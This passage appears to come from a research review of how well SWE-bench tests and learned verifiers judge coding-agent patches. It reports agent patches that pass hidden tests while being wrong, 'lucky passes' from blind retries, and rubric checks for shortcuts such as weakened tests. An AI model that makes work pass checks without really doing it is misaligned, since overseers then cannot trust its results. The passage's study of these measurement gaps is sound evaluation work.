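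Most of the undecided cases depend on details that the issue leaves open. One matplotlib issue reports that the program crashes when it saves a figure to a file in a certain way. The agent's patch and the reference patch both stop the crash. But when the figure is reloaded, the reference patch keeps its drawing surface available, while the agent's patch leaves it empty. The issue doesn't specify which behaviour the user needs.

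The 11% estimate counts only patches that are certainly wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%. Better tests alone can't narrow that range, because someone first has to decide what the program should do.

Half of the 22 wrong patches fix the issue but break something else. In one SymPy task, creating an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off wrongly raises an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skips the check in that mode, which removes the error but also lets SymPy accept points whose coordinates really are imaginary. Agents' patches seem to make unnecessary changes more often than they omit necessary ones. Of the 77 inspected patches, 21 behaved differently from the reference patch because they changed something it left alone, and only 4 because they left out a change. A verifier could learn to penalize such additions,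 but not from labels that mark these patches as successes.

The third row comes from Yu and colleagues, who had GPT-4o write extra tests and reviewed by hand the cases where an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, so the 15.7% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. They also found 92 wrong patches, an average of 3.5 per weakly tested task. If wrong patches from several agents pass because of the same gap in a task's tests, the errors are closer to systematic than to random.

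Some wrong labels also came from errors in the program that SWE-bench uses to read test results from logs. In some Django logs, a test's name and its result are on different lines, and the program recorded a comment, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. A corrected version exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passing. Together, the corrected program and the extra tests exposed 169.

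The last row is from METR. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed passing patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 patches that developers had written and the projects had merged years ago, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, and the figure of one half includes this adjustment. Before the adjustment, the maintainers' rejection rate for passing patches was between half and two thirds.

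Maintainers judge patches on more than correctness. They rejected some for not fixing the issue or for breaking other code, and others for style or for ignoring the project's conventions. METR points out that the agents had one try and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. The result is good evidence that passing the tests isn't enough for a merge, but much weaker evidence about how many patches are wrong or what agents could do with a second try.

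Tests also make the opposite error of rejecting correct patches, which was the main problem OpenAI found in its audit of hard tasks. But METR's maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The two results are compatible, because unfair tests are likely to be more common among the tasks that models fail. Estimates for the whole benchmark still differ. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of tasks are flawed, while OpenAI's audit implies at least 16%.

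### Passing by luck

An agent can also reach a passing patch through a process that nobody would want it to repeat. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this a lucky pass in *AgentLens*. Of 1,136 passing attempts by eight models at 47 tasks, they classified 122 (10.7%) as lucky passes.

The method uses fixed rules and no language model. A program labels each step of an attempt as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. For each task, it merges several other passing attempts into a map of routes that worked. It scores an attempt on how much of this map the attempt covers, whether its steps follow a sensible order, and how often it goes backwards or blindly retries. The method classifies passing attempts with a low score as lucky.

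| Kind of lucky pass | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Repeated tries until one works | 42 |
| Incomplete fix | 41 |
| Short edit with no checking | 19 |
| Valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Aimless exploration | 5 |

The share varies between models, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, and so does the kind. Claude Opus 4.6 made 17 of the 19 short, unchecked edits, while all five cases of aimless exploration came from GPT-4.1. In one of those, it fixed a Django bug with a one-line edit, ran the tests successfully, and then took 57 more steps that achieved nothing.

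An agent that tries things until one works may still end up with a good patch, so 10.7% should not be read as the share of passing patches that are wrong. Sahoo and colleagues describe 15 of the 122 attempts as valid. The program automatically labels 41 fixes "incomplete", largely because they have little in common with other passing attempts, and nobody tested whether anything was missing from them.

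GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-4.1 both passed a task from requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, with no edit to the library in their logs. GPT-5.3-Codex took six steps, in which it wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and GPT-4.1 took 34. Either the logs leave out an edit or the tests pass without a fix. This task accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes.

The *AgentLens* results also suggest that a learned verifier could reach its AUC largely from the path an agent took through the repository. The main *AgentLens* score separates passing from failing attempts with an AUC of 0.766, and simply comparing an attempt with the most similar passing one reaches 0.805. Both methods rely on which files and lines the agent visited and in what order, and neither evaluates whether the new code is right. SWE-RM's AUC on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash was similar, at 0.783, though the attempts differ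 and *AgentLens* has the advantage of knowing which other attempts at the task passed.

None of these four studies ran a learned verifier on the patches it questioned, so we don't know whether one would detect anything wrong with them. Finding out would take fairly little work. Yu and colleagues have 92 patches that pass but are wrong, and 492 other passing patches for the same 26 tasks. A researcher could score all 584 with a verifier and compute the AUC within each task, treating the 92 as failures. Since every patch passed, a verifier that only predicts the original test results should have an AUC close to 0.5. A clearly higher AUC would be direct evidence that the verifier has learned something the tests don't measure.

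### Problems that rubrics flag and tests miss

Raghavendra and colleagues come closest to such a test, although they used prompted models instead of a trained scorer. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for which GPT-5 had graded patches against rubrics written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave GPT-5 the issue, the reference patch and the hidden tests, and had it decide whether each rubric-based judgement was useful.

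For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, GPT-5 rated 54% of the rubric's criticisms as useful. In the useful ones, the patch had most often missed the root cause of the bug or failed to handle an edge case. The other 46% were not useful, for example because the rubric required one particular fix or was repetitive. Where the rubric and the tests agreed about a patch, 78% of the judgements were useful. Rubrics are therefore less reliable when they disagree with the tests, which is when they could add information.

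A cutoff of 0.7 is also fairly strict, since the developers' own fixes average only 0.82 on these rubrics. And because GPT-5 both scored the patches and assessed the scores, it could make the same mistake twice. For instance, it may wrongly believe that a patch ignores an edge case, lower the score, and later confirm its own objection. Running a test for that edge case would show whether the patch handles it. Objections raised in rubric scoring could guide which tests to write, much as PatchDiff turns a suspected difference between two patches into a test that shows it.

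Passing patches score close to the maximum on the rubrics for meeting the stated requirements and for avoiding shortcuts such as weakened tests. They lose points mainly for unnecessary edits. This is the one point on which the rubric scores match the findings of Wang, Pradel and Liu, since many of the inspected patches also differed from the reference patch in this way. Some of the lost points may reflect a flaw in the rubrics, which can be too strict about which files a patch should change.

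This analysis shows that a verifier can raise sensible objections to passing patches. It doesn't show how many passing patches have real faults, or how many of those faults the rubrics miss. It also doesn't cover verifiers trained on test results, because neither Claude nor GPT-5 had that training here.

### Learning from what happens to the code

Training on an outcome other than tests also avoids the shared labels. The rubric-supervised critic by Wang and colleagues at OpenHands learns partly from real coding sessions, in which a user makes a request, the agent works until it signals that it has finished, and the user replies. Each request and the work that follows it form a segment.

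When the user turns the work into a pull request, the team can check how much of the agent's code is still there at the end:

code survival = lines from the segment in the final merged change / all lines the segment added or modified

If an agent writes 40 lines and 30 of them reach the merged version, code survival is 0.75. The best-performing version of the critic treats a segment as a success only if its survival is exactly 1, so this segment would count as a failure.

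Only about 4% of the 151,837 segments have this label, so the 4-billion-parameter critic also learns from the 24 features, which OpenAI's o3 model marked in every segment. Thirteen of these features are mistakes by the agent, such as repeating steps without making progress or skipping tests. Most of the others are user reactions, such as correcting the agent or asking it to undo its work.

The next table compares three versions, all of which were also trained on 4,238 attempts at SWE-Gym tasks. Each version selects from eight attempts at each of the 148 SWE-bench Verified tasks that had both passing and failing attempts.

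| Training | AUC for code survival | Best@8 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym attempts only | 0.45 | 45.6% |
| With code survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| With code survival and the 24 features | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The critic trained only on benchmark attempts does no better than chance at predicting whether real code survives. Its AUC for predicting whether a project will merge a pull request is 0.48. Wang and colleagues conclude that passing tests corresponds poorly to real outcomes.

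That may be true, but this critic is weak evidence for it because the critic also predicts test results poorly. Its AUC on SWE-bench Verified is only 0.59, and its choices there are 12.3 points worse than random ones. A verifier that can't pick passing patches on a benchmark is unlikely to do well on longer, messier sessions with real users. Running a strong benchmark-trained verifier such as SWE-RM on the same segments would be more informative. If it also scored near 0.5, the gap between tests and real outcomes would be much harder to dispute.

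Training on real outcomes clearly helps, but the best critic is far from reliable. About 54% of the labelled test segments survived in full, so a critic that approved everything would be right 54% of the time. The best critic's approvals are right 60% of the time. Code survival is an imperfect measure of correctness. Code with a bug that nobody notices before the merge counts as a success, and good code counts as a failure if the user changes their mind about the feature. But the errors in code survival should differ from those of hidden tests, so it is valuable as a second check.

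The critic also depends partly on tests. Its training set has 4,266 segments with a survival label and almost as many SWE-Gym attempts, whose outcomes come from tests.

### How far the critic's gains carry over

The full critic beats a random choice by 15.9 points, but only on the 148 tasks where the choice matters. This gain is about 24 tasks, or 4.7 points on the full set of 500.

Much of even this gain may come from mixing two models' attempts in the pool. Four of the eight attempts at each task came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. When the critic chose among four attempts by one model, it gained only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. With four attempts drawn from the mixed pool, it gained 14.8 points, so the smaller number of attempts doesn't explain the difference. The critic seems to be much better at choosing between the two models' attempts than between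 attempts by the same model. It could do this by judging the code, or by recognising the style of whichever model tends to succeed on these tasks. The comparison isn't exact if the single-model results include tasks where all four attempts passed or all four failed, since the critic's choice makes no difference there. Still, the gain from using the critic with a single model is likely to be closer to 3 points than to 16.

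The 24 features seem to make the critic less dependent on one model. Without them, the critic gained 7.0 points for Sonnet but did 8.1 points worse than random for Opus. The features don't guarantee this benefit, however, since a critic with the same 24 features fell back to 45.6% when it was trained to predict the exact survival figure instead of a yes-or-no label.

*Dockerless* reports a less encouraging outside measurement. In its comparison of verifiers, the "OpenHands Critic" had an AUC of 0.486 on attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, which is no better than chance. The paper cites the rubric-supervised critic from 2026, so this isn't the larger critic that OpenHands described in 2025, but the paper doesn't name the exact model file. Wang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.62 for their best critic on the same benchmark. With 500 attempts, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that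 large.

The attempts are a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues tested the critic on two Claude models in the OpenHands scaffold, which also supplied its real-world training data. Half of the attempts in *Dockerless* came from SWE-agent, a scaffold with different tools and a different record format. A critic that has learned to identify good work in OpenHands may fail to identify it elsewhere. *Dockerless* may also have used a different input format from the one the critic was designed for.

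Code survival can also be used to select training data without a critic. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on 3,673 real segments whose code had survived in full, and its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.6% to 50.4%. Fine-tuning on the same number of random segments gave 46.2%, and using the same number chosen by the critic gave 47.8%. Training on code that users kept therefore improved results on hidden tests too. The critic's selection added only six tasks to the original model's total, compared with 19 for selection by actual survival, which the critic was trained to predict.
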